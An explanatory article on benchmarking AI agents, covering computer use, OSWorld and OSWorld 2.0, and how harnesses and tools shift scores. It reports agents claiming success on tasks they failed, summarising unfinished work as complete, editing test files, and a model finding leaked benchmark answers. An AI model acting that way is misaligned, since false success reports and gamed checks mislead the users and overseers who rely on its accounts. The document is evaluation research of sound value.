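An agent that fails a task may still have done most of it. For *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran Zapier's 657 private tasks and gave credit for each objective completed. It also counted broken guardrails. A guardrail is a check that passes at the start and that the agent must not cause to fail, such as one that no email has gone to the wrong team. Claude Fable 5, with some help from Claude Opus 4.8, completed 73% of its objectives, but its score fell to 48.6% once broken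 guardrails counted against it. In OpenAI's table, the same model scores 17.4% for tasks completed in full.

The gap is so large because missing any one objective means failing the whole task. If a task has ten objectives and an agent has an independent 94% chance of meeting each one (invented figures again), it completes the task about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). Which measure matters depends on the work. A half-finished list of customers to call is still useful, but a win notice with the wrong amount may be worse than none.

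Every model in that July comparison broke guardrails. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the fewest violations, averaging 0.46 per task, while Qwen3.7 Plus averaged 1.26. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led with 79.3% on the measure that takes guardrails into account, and the best models were completing about 94% of objectives, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Several small, old models now have no violations, presumably because they do almost nothing. A low violation count is reassuring only if the agent also gets its work done.

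Finance was the hardest area in July, when the models completed about a third of its objectives on average, compared with around 60% in support and operations. In Zapier's November results, the best model fully completed 65% of finance tasks but only 46% of support tasks. The July figures are averages over many models and the November figures are for the best one, but finance no longer seems to be a particular weakness of the leading models.

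Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. In one analysis by Zapier, Anthropic's Opus did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. Agents also stopped searching when a first search found nothing, or handled only some of the items on a list and then summarised the job as if they had finished it. These models are older than the current leaders, and OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra makes fewer inaccurate claims.

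### Assistants that start work on their own

The agents in AutomationBench work alone after the first message and can't ask questions. An always-on assistant doesn't even need a request from the user. The host can start the tool loop when an event occurs, such as the supplier's complaint arriving, and the model can find the contract and prepare a reply before the user opens the mailbox.

Such an assistant needs lasting access to many accounts. Companies are extending that access. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) reports that the company connected Search and Gemini Spark, one of its AI products, to more everyday apps. Wider access doesn't settle whether the assistant should act while the user is away. If it waits for approval, the reply to the supplier sits in the drafts folder until the user returns. If it sends the reply without approval, nobody can correct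 it first, and a user who never saw the complaint has no particular reason to check what the assistant told the supplier.

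## Computer use: operating software through the screen

Someone has to build each connector, and a lot of software has none. A small company may record its payments in a fifteen-year-old program that has no programming interface through which other software could send it requests. But the program does have menus and buttons, so a model that can read the screen and control the mouse and keyboard can use it much as an employee would. AI companies call this computer use.

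### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks the model to schedule an invoice for payment on 27 November in this old program:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request.
2. The model interprets the picture. It recognises the program's main window and a menu labelled "Purchases".
3. The model chooses an action. It writes a tool call to click at x = 212, y = 48, counted in pixels from the top left corner of the screen.
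4. The harness passes the click to the operating system, which treats it like a click from a real mouse.
5. After a short pause, the harness takes a new screenshot. If the menu has opened, the model picks the next item. If an error message has appeared instead, the model has to deal with that.

Computer use is the ordinary tool loop with a screenshot as the result. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-use model of the same name from Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLANG Lab. The model gets only screenshots and sends only mouse and keyboard actions. Some other agents also get a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen.

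Screenshots soon fill a model's context. Qwen-CUA can see at most 20, and when a task exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the oldest with a line of text, ten at a time. It keeps the model's written reasoning, so an invoice number from an early screenshot stays in context only if the model wrote it down.

Step 3 depends on visual grounding, finding the pixels that correspond to a description such as "the Save button". A 24 × 24 pixel toolbar icon covers about 0.03% of a 1920 × 1080 screen. If the harness halves the screenshot's width and height before sending it to the model, the icon is 12 pixels wide in the model's view, and a click 7 pixels to the side of its centre will miss. The harness must then double the model's coordinates before clicking.

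On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating interface elements in professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that clicks in the wrong place doesn't necessarily fail its task, because the next screenshot usually shows that the click did nothing or opened the wrong menu.

Screen control is slow because the model has to process a new screenshot after almost every action. Its advantage is that the same few actions work in old office programs, websites that change often and specialised design software, without anyone having to build a tool for each.

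### From a developers' test to the user's own Mac

The early products differed in which computer the model controlled. Developers who tried Anthropic's test version in October 2024 had to supply the computer. OpenAI's Operator (January 2025) used a web browser on OpenAI's servers, and ChatGPT agent later had a whole virtual computer. Google offered developers a computer-use version of Gemini 2.5 in 2025 and later built the ability into Gemini 3.5 Flash.

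On 19 November 2026, Google added computer use to Gemini's Mac app for paying users in the United States, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*. Gemini finds the right program on the user's computer, makes a plan and can carry out dozens of actions in a background window while the user does something else. The user chooses which apps Gemini may access, can pause it, and approves important actions.

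Unlike an agent in a remote browser, an agent on the user's own computer can use the programs installed there, such as the old payments program, but only while that computer is running. Deutscher notes that two rivals, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, can also keep working on a virtual machine when the user's computer is offline.

### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of computer use, a set of 369 tasks in real programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In one task, the agent has to fill the background of a picture with green without changing the object in front. When the agent stops, a script checks the resulting files and settings, so the agent can take any route to the right result.

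In the original tests, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. Models struggled mainly with visual grounding and with knowing how the programs worked. The team repaired many faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the repaired version, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the test's successor. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%.

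These scores don't show that agents now use computers better than people do. The human figure was measured before the repairs, and it comes from college students who probably had to learn some of the programs as they went.

The tasks are also simpler than the name "computer use" suggests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined all 361 tasks that don't involve Google Drive. The median task needs six actions, and only about 12% need more than 20. About 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, and in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python. A model can therefore improve its score by getting better at code without getting better at using a screen.

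Some tasks mostly test whether the agent can guess what the instruction means. In one, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether that meant moving the box or the text inside it. The test has also changed over time. The July 2025 repair changed most of the instructions, later edits changed another 10%, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. Part of the rise in scores since 2024 may come from the repairs.

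### Wrong verdicts

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which it considers normal for an AI benchmark. Some checks are too strict. One car-hire task gives only the dates, but the checking script also requires pick-up and return times of noon. Other checks are too lax. In a task to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, the script accepts any smaller number, including an unreadable 10%.

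*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often strict checks and broken tasks produce false failures. The study examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified. Two AI models reviewed each attempt, and people judged every case on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the rest. Ten of the 57 OSWorld-Verified failures (17.5%) were wrong verdicts. In eight of these, the agent had solved the task in a way the script didn't recognise, and in the other two the task was broken. One of the broken tasks was to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery.

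Across all five benchmarks, the rate was 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Dong and colleagues didn't examine recorded successes, so they would have missed an agent that zoomed out to 10% and passed. The study therefore can't show whether published scores are too low overall. But with this many errors, the difference between 86% and 90% on OSWorld-Verified may be due more to the faulty tasks than to the agents.

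The 122 genuine failures came more from bad plans and missing checks than from clicks in the wrong place. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had found that grounding, or locating the right place on the screen to act, was a main weakness, so the problem seems to have shifted from individual clicks to planning and checking the whole task.

### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. They involve desktop programs for work such as video editing and engineering design, and 31 websites that the researchers host, including copies of an email service, a bank and a team chat.

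In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must learn the company's rules from a guide, find the right amounts among receipts and bank charges, and fill in an old reimbursement website. It needs personal details that appear only in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. The documents contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask a simulated user, who answers from a fixed set of facts.

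Each workflow has 27.25 checkpoints on average. The binary score is the share of workflows in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score also gives credit for unfinished work. Scripts do most of the checking. A language model judges matters such as whether an email is appropriate, which account for 11.53% of the total score. These are the results with a limit of 500 steps, where "batched" means that the model could send several actions before the next screenshot:

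| Model | Actions | Binary | Partial | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 481.8 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597.1 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 149.8 | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | $35.80 |
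| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253.3 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 326.7 | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | Single | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179.3 | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8% | 21.5% | 173.5 | $3.80 |

The paper's headline average of 318 tool calls comes from Claude Opus 4.7 with single actions, which was not the best agent. Dividing cost by binary score gives about $350 per finished workflow for Opus 4.8 with batched actions and $185 for Opus 4.7 with batched actions, which scored 2.4 points lower.

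GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed any workflow that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Length isn't the only difficulty, since 44.4% of the workflows that take people under half an hour were hard for the agents and only 11.1% were easy.

A moving pop-up on a travel site is easy for a person to close but hard for an agent. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot and clicks there, but by the time the click arrives, the pop-up has moved.

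Most of the reported failures are less mechanical. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the spending rules while the agent worked. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. In an engineering task, agents built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. When an application lacked financial evidence, weaker agents submitted it incomplete instead of asking the user.

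Agents could have caught some of these mistakes by checking their work, but they rarely did. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from errors and repairing them. In the expense task, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and then submitted a claim that still had wrong or missing details.

OSWorld 2.0 also tests more than screen control. GPT-5.5 used code, files and programming interfaces for 78% of its activity, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its activity about equally between these and the screen. Epoch AI's reservation about the original OSWorld therefore still applies. It applies even more to Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, where graphical software is the main tool for only 34% of the public tasks.

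### Later scores

Agents improved quickly after June, but the published figures come from different versions of the test:

| System | Binary | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Leaderboard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Leaderboard |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | Developer's report, screen only |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Developer's report |
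| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer's report, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 72.6% | Offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not reported | 70.2% | Offline subset |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 65.7% | Offline subset |

The leaderboard rows are from Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, and the figures for Sai and Fable 5.1 are from Steel. Snorkel AI also lists a second entry for Claude Opus 5, again at maximum effort with batched actions, that scored 31.4% binary and 68.3% partial. A different release of the test or a different set of tasks could explain the gap, but it is large enough to warrant some caution about the 44.3% figure.

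GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access, not the share of workflows it finishes. Its binary score can't be worked out from this figure, since systems with similar partial scores can have very different binary scores. Sai has a partial score of 73.0% and a binary score of 28.3%, while Muse Spark 1.3 has a lower partial score but a binary score of 39.3%.

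OpenAI also estimates that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median person needs 96 minutes for a task from the full set, though a person's work would presumably need less correction.

### The arithmetic of long chains

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one, then

**P(success) = pⁿ**

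A small change in p makes little difference to a short task and a huge difference to a long one:

| Success per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

Agents take about 30 steps per task on average in the original OSWorld. If any wrong step fails the task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish about 74% of tasks that long, but only about 4% of the 318-step tasks in OSWorld 2.0. To finish half of those, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right.

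Real agents depart from this formula in several ways. They can notice and repair errors. If e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the formula becomes

**P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ**

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 1%), repairing 80% of those errors (r = 80%) raises its chance of completing 318 steps from 4% to 53%, without any improvement in its first attempts. The small effort agents spend on repair therefore matters a lot.

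Many steps also can't ruin a task. Waiting made up 13.9% of all actions in the OSWorld 2.0 analysis, and an agent that scrolls too far can usually just scroll back. An agent may also take extra steps to check its work. Claude Opus 4.8 finished slightly more tasks with batched actions than with single ones, even though it made 481.8 tool calls per task instead of 190.5. If every call carried the same independent risk of ruining the task, the longer runs should have done much worse.

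Errors are also not independent. An agent that misses an email about new spending rules will make repeated wrong purchases because of that one mistake. Some tasks contain a step that the agent almost never gets right, such as closing the moving pop-up, and high average accuracy on the other steps doesn't help. The formula is best used to show how demanding long tasks are, but it can't predict an agent's score from its accuracy at clicking.

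### Adding direct tools

An agent can avoid much of the chain if one tool call replaces a series of clicks. Installing an add-on in a code editor, for example, takes at least four steps on the screen and one with the right tool. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWORLD-MCP*, measured what such tools add. They ran agents on 361 OSWorld tasks, first with eleven basic operations such as click, type and scroll, then with the same operations plus 158 MCP tools. The harness offered only the tools relevant to the program in use. These are averages over three runs with a limit of 50 steps:

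| Agent | Screen only | Screen and tools | Change in average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 to 29.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 to 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 to 21.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 to 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 to 20.1 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 to 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 to 37.2 |

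Tools helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 the most, and both were poor at using the screen. Agents that could already use the screen adequately gained 2 to 5 points.

No agent got worse overall, but two got worse on part of the test. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 12.3% to 11.7% on the 250 tasks where the researchers had judged a tool useful, and it also took more steps. OpenAI's o3 fell from 17.4% to 16.8% on the other 111 tasks. Each drop is at most two tasks, so chance could easily explain both. Qwen2.5-VL's extra steps are better evidence that a weak model can waste effort on tools.

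Jia and colleagues also conclude that models use tools too seldom, because the highest "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3%, for Claude Sonnet 4. But that low rate mostly reflects failed tasks. The measure counts a task only if the agent both made what the researchers considered the right choice about using tools and completed the task, so it can't be higher than Claude's success rate of 43.3%. Claude made the right choice by their standard in about 84% of the tasks it completed.

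The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers created 72 candidate tools from programs that o3 had written to solve OSWorld's own tasks. They later removed tools that fitted only a single task, but the remaining set probably still suits this test better than an ordinary collection of tools would. Selecting which tools the model saw also mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all 158 tools at once, its score with a limit of 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

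### Mixing the screen with the command line

Like a code interpreter, a command line is a more general shortcut than a set of tools. The Qwen team added one on MyPCBench, a test that uses one person's files, accounts and history. Qwen3.7's average run shortened from 69.3 turns to 53.4, but its score fell from 51.6 to 41.8. Qwen-CUA's average run shortened from 63.6 turns to 49.1, and its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1. The *Qwen-CUA* paper attributes the losses to switching between the screen and the command line at the wrong moment, and expects training to fix this. That may be right, but the experiment shows only that these two models scored higher without the command line.

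Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, had better results with a harness that decides when to switch. It divides the work among three copies of a model:

- A manager keeps a written record of what the task still requires and assigns one piece of work at a time, either on the screen or on the command line.
- An executor does that piece, starting with a fresh context.
- An auditor inspects the result without changing it, and the manager marks the work as finished only if the auditor's evidence supports that.

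On OSWorld 2.0, this raised Qwen 3.7-Plus from 2.8% to 8.3% binary and from 21.5% to 35.2% partial. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 20.6% to 35.3% binary on a subset of 34 tasks, which is 12 finished tasks instead of 7. (The paper's summary gives 20.0% and 34.3%, the result of dividing the same numbers by 35.)

Access to the command line probably isn't the main reason for these gains. On WeaveBench, whose tasks require both the screen and the command line, Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 51.8% to 80.7% when the researchers put their harness around Claude Code. It also rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks don't use the screen. All three tests included the written record and the independent checks.

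One WeaveBench task required the agent to apply heading styles through LibreOffice. The ordinary agent edited the document's file directly, saw that the headings looked right and stopped, scoring zero. With the new harness, the executor used LibreOffice's menus and the auditor then confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file, for a score of 0.89.

Checking costs money, though. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote 3.6 times as much text per task with the harness as without it, and the auditor accounted for about a quarter of that text. On 17 game-related tasks from WeaveBench, the harness raised the average scores of both Qwen and Claude Opus 4.7. It more than tripled Qwen's token use but cut Opus's by a third, possibly because stronger models need fewer repeated attempts.

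## How much of a score is due to the tools

In the harness with a manager and an auditor, Qwen 3.7-Plus finished about three times as many OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but it also wrote 3.6 times as much text. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra work rather than the checks. Most comparisons of a model with and without tools have a similar problem, because adding a tool nearly always changes something else.

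### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison keeps the model, tasks, instructions and budget the same and changes only the tool, which is harder than it sounds.

Models tend to use more computing time when they have tools. A model might write a few thousand tokens when it answers from memory, but read and write a million with a search engine. It might have gained some of the same points just by thinking for longer. A web search can also find the test's own answers, as happened with BrowseComp. This raises the score without making the tool more useful for new questions. The run with tools often uses a different harness too, which may manage the model's memory better or let it retry after an error.

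Taking tools away can also handicap a model that has learned to rely on them. If training rewarded a model for writing code whenever it saw a chart, a prompt that forbids code puts it in a situation it was never trained for. Its score without tools will then be lower than a similar model could have reached if trained without them, so the gain from tools will look too large. Researchers can check this by training a second model without tools, but that is expensive.

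Researchers can test a tool against a placebo, much as they test a drug against a dummy pill. The placebo tool has the same name and description as the real one but returns useless results. If a model does just as well with the placebo, any gain from the real tool didn't come from the information it returned.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, created it with the data company Scale AI, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Zoom started this leaderboard partly because the official one leaves tools out. Developers often publish HLE scores with and without tools, so it is one of the few tests where outsiders can calculate how much tools raise the scores of leading models.

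Techzine's *Anthropic improves AI coding with Claude Opus 4.6* gives ranges of 36.6 to 50 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 40 to 53.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, evidently the scores without and with tools. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's self-reported scores.

| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Gain as share of failures |
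|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 36.6% | 50.0% | 13.4 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

The last column is the gain divided by the share of questions the model got wrong without tools. For Mythos Preview, that is 7.9 / 43.2, or 18%.

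The gap shrank from 13.0 points for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 7.9 for its Mythos Preview, mostly because Mythos Preview had fewer wrong answers left to fix. Tools cut its failures by almost as large a percentage as they cut Opus 4.6's. DeepSeek's model came later and has the largest gap of the four, so there is no general trend across companies.

A shrinking gap between scores with and without tools can mean that the model now knows or can work out what it used to look up, or that no search or calculation can answer the remaining questions. A growing gap might come from better training in tool use or from a bigger budget for the run with tools. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists scores with tools of 63.6% for Claude Opus 5, 63.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, all close to Mythos Preview's earlier score. These models probably do better than Mythos Preview without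 tools, which would make their gaps even smaller, but the table has no tool-free scores to confirm this.

None of these gains comes from tools alone. With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from its programs. The harness also condensed its context every 50,000 tokens, and the model could use up to 3 million tokens in total. Another Claude entry in LLM Reference was capped at 1 million tokens, so two scores "with tools" may reflect different token budgets.

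To keep leaked answers out, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss HLE and had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript. Anthropic counted a question as wrong if the tested model had found the answer in such a source. After improving this check, Anthropic (2026) found three more cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 among the 2,500 questions and lowered its score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. The leaks that the first check missed therefore hardly affected the score.

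### One model in two harnesses

A change of harness can affect a score much more than leaks do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

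| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

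The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points when both run at maximum effort and 80.5 points when both run at low effort. A bigger budget can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. In those runs, Astra didn't have to reconstruct its earlier thinking from its notes, but it had the same moves available in the games.

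Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it treats every model the same way. The Provider Adapter result better shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra's 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions that Astra's harness had two changed settings. Readers who miss the footnote will attribute the whole lead to the model, though part of it comes from the harness.

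In a separate experiment, Astra played the games with a sandbox where it could run code, and it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

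A harness can raise a score this much without making the model more capable. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models improve their own harnesses over three rounds, separately for each of eight programming languages, based on what had gone wrong in attempts to repair code. Many of the successful changes prevented simple mistakes, such as submitting code that didn't compile, editing a test file, or never running the relevant test. Where models rarely made these mistakes, the new harnesses added almost nothing. All three models gained about zero in Python, and GPT-5-mini gained little in any language. Yang and colleagues conclude that a harness closes the gap between what a model can do and what it does, but doesn't increase what the model can do. Astra's results fit this explanation, because the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved was Astra's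 own.

### Which problems the tools solved

The gain from a tool is a net figure, so it can hide how many answers the tool fixed and how many it ruined. Researchers have to compare the runs with and without the tool problem by problem to count each.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents that answer questions about images. Both can write Python code while reasoning, for example to crop a photo or calculate a figure from a chart. In the paper's opening example, an agent is asked what a glove in a photo of street food is made of. It writes a program that reloads and displays the same photo, without zooming or cropping, and then answers. A model without tools gets the question right on its first try.

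The researchers compared the normal runs of two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with two alternatives: the same agent with a prompt that forbade code, and a separate text-only model that they had trained on questions from DeepEyesV2's training data after removing the tool calls. At least one alternative also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme did. Tools were therefore necessary for 6.8% of DeepEyesV2's correct answers and 4.0% of Thyme's.

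These overlaps are a little flattering to the tool-free side, which had two chances at every problem. The comparison between DeepEyesV2 and its own tool-free run avoids this. It covers only the cases in which the agent called a tool:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without tools** | 52.3% | 9.4% |
| **Wrong without tools** | 9.3% | 29.0% |

DeepEyesV2 was right both with and without tools in 52.3% of cases. Tools corrected its answer in another 9.3% and spoiled it in 9.4%. It was therefore right in 61.6% of cases with tools and 61.7% without them, a tool gain of −0.1 points.

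In the table, DeepEyesV2 got 38.3% of the cases wrong without tools, and tools fixed about a quarter of those (9.3 / 38.3 = 24%). Tools made a smaller share of the right answers wrong (9.4 / 61.7 = 15%), but there were many more right answers to begin with. If the agent had called a tool only when it would otherwise have been wrong, it could have kept all 93 corrections without losing any right answers. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, since an agent's answers can vary between runs even with the same tools.

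Whether tools corrected more answers than they spoiled depended on the task. When the agent had to read text in images, tools corrected 3.7% of cases and spoiled 6.2%. With real-world photos, they corrected 9.0% and spoiled 7.2%. For Thyme, tools corrected 4.5% of cases overall and spoiled 4.0%, but it called them much less often. Its results for charts come from only 16 cases.

Guo and colleagues also had an AI model judge what each tool call contributed, and they checked 40% of the sample by hand. On chart problems, 56.6% of DeepEyesV2's runs used the tool mainly to confirm what the agent had already inferred. When the judge found that the agent had used new, correct information from a tool, the tool-free run still solved 59.7% of the same problems.

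Another experiment kept DeepEyesV2's tool calls but replaced the results with blanks before the agent gave its final answer. On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, the agent scored 88.1% normally, 83.3% when it couldn't write code, and 87.1% when it wrote code but saw no results. So about 4 of the 5 points the agent lost without code didn't depend on the tool's results. Writing the code may have helped the agent organise its reasoning, or the ban on code may have disrupted how it normally worked. The text-only model, which had no habit of writing code, scored 83.4%, close to the agent's score without code. This slightly favours the first explanation, though that model's training differed in other ways.

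These findings come from two small open models whose tools mostly reprocess a picture the model can already see, so they don't show that tools are useless in general. On the reasoning questions in CharXiv, a test based on charts from scientific papers, DeepEyesV2 scored 45.9% with tools and 46.2% without. Larger models do gain from similar tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, reports that a Claude Opus model rose from 68.7% to 77% on CharXiv with a tool for cropping images, and that GPT-5.2 rose from 82% to 89% with Python. Some of those gains may come from extra computing time, but they are too large to dismiss.

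### Real and placebo tools for searching code

If tools mostly confirmed what a model already knew, it should score about as well with useless tool results as with useful ones. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, tested this on the first part of a coding agent's job, finding the functions that need to change. Bellam pre-registered the study in October 2026, fixing the hypotheses, statistical tests and criteria for success before running the main tasks. Pre-registration prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best-looking result.

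Nine open models each worked on 500 problems from SWE-bench, five times with each of three sets of tools. With the basic set, a model could search the code for exact text, read files and list folders. The full set added a search by meaning and tools for following links between parts of the program, such as which function calls which. The placebo set looked identical to the full set, but its added tools returned random parts of the same program. A model passed if the first ten locations it submitted included every function that needed changing.

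| Model | Basic set | Full set | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6% | 22.6% | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8% | 25.4% | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.2 |

(Bellam calculated the gains before rounding.) Seven models clearly gained. Qwen3-32B's result narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma 4 12B's result is weak evidence either way because the model submitted no answer in 55% of its attempts.

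The placebo tools didn't help. Most models scored within about 1 point of their scores with the basic set, and eight of the nine did better with the real tools. The placebo tools' random results lowered the scores of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B by 2.0 points and Gemma 4 E2B by 4.4. The gain therefore came from the information in the real tools' results, which is the opposite of what happened to DeepEyesV2 on ChartQA.

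Companies would like to know whether a cheap model with good tools can replace an expensive one. Bellam compared Qwen3-4B with the full set of tools and Qwen3-32B with the basic set on 1,250 problems, and decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 5 points. The small model scored 4.6 points lower, but the uncertainty range extended to 6.0, so the comparison did not show that the shortfall was within the limit. The result was also sensitive to the wording of the instructions. In a check on wording, the gap was 7.4 points with the main prompt, and 4.3 and 0.4 points with two paraphrases.

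Larger models gained less partly because they already came across all the right code more often with the basic set. Qwen3-32B did so in 63% of its attempts, compared with 37% for the 4B model and 27% for the 1.7B. To test how well models use a right answer once they see it, Bellam inserted the correct locations into the results of an opening search. This raised the 32B model's score by 21.4 points and the 4B model's by 16.4, but the 1.7B model's by only 6.9, even though that model had the most room to improve.

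How much a tool raises a score also depends on what the model has without it. When Bellam replaced the basic set with a plain command line, the 32B model found the right code less often without the extra tools, and adding them raised its score by 10.2 points instead of 2.6.

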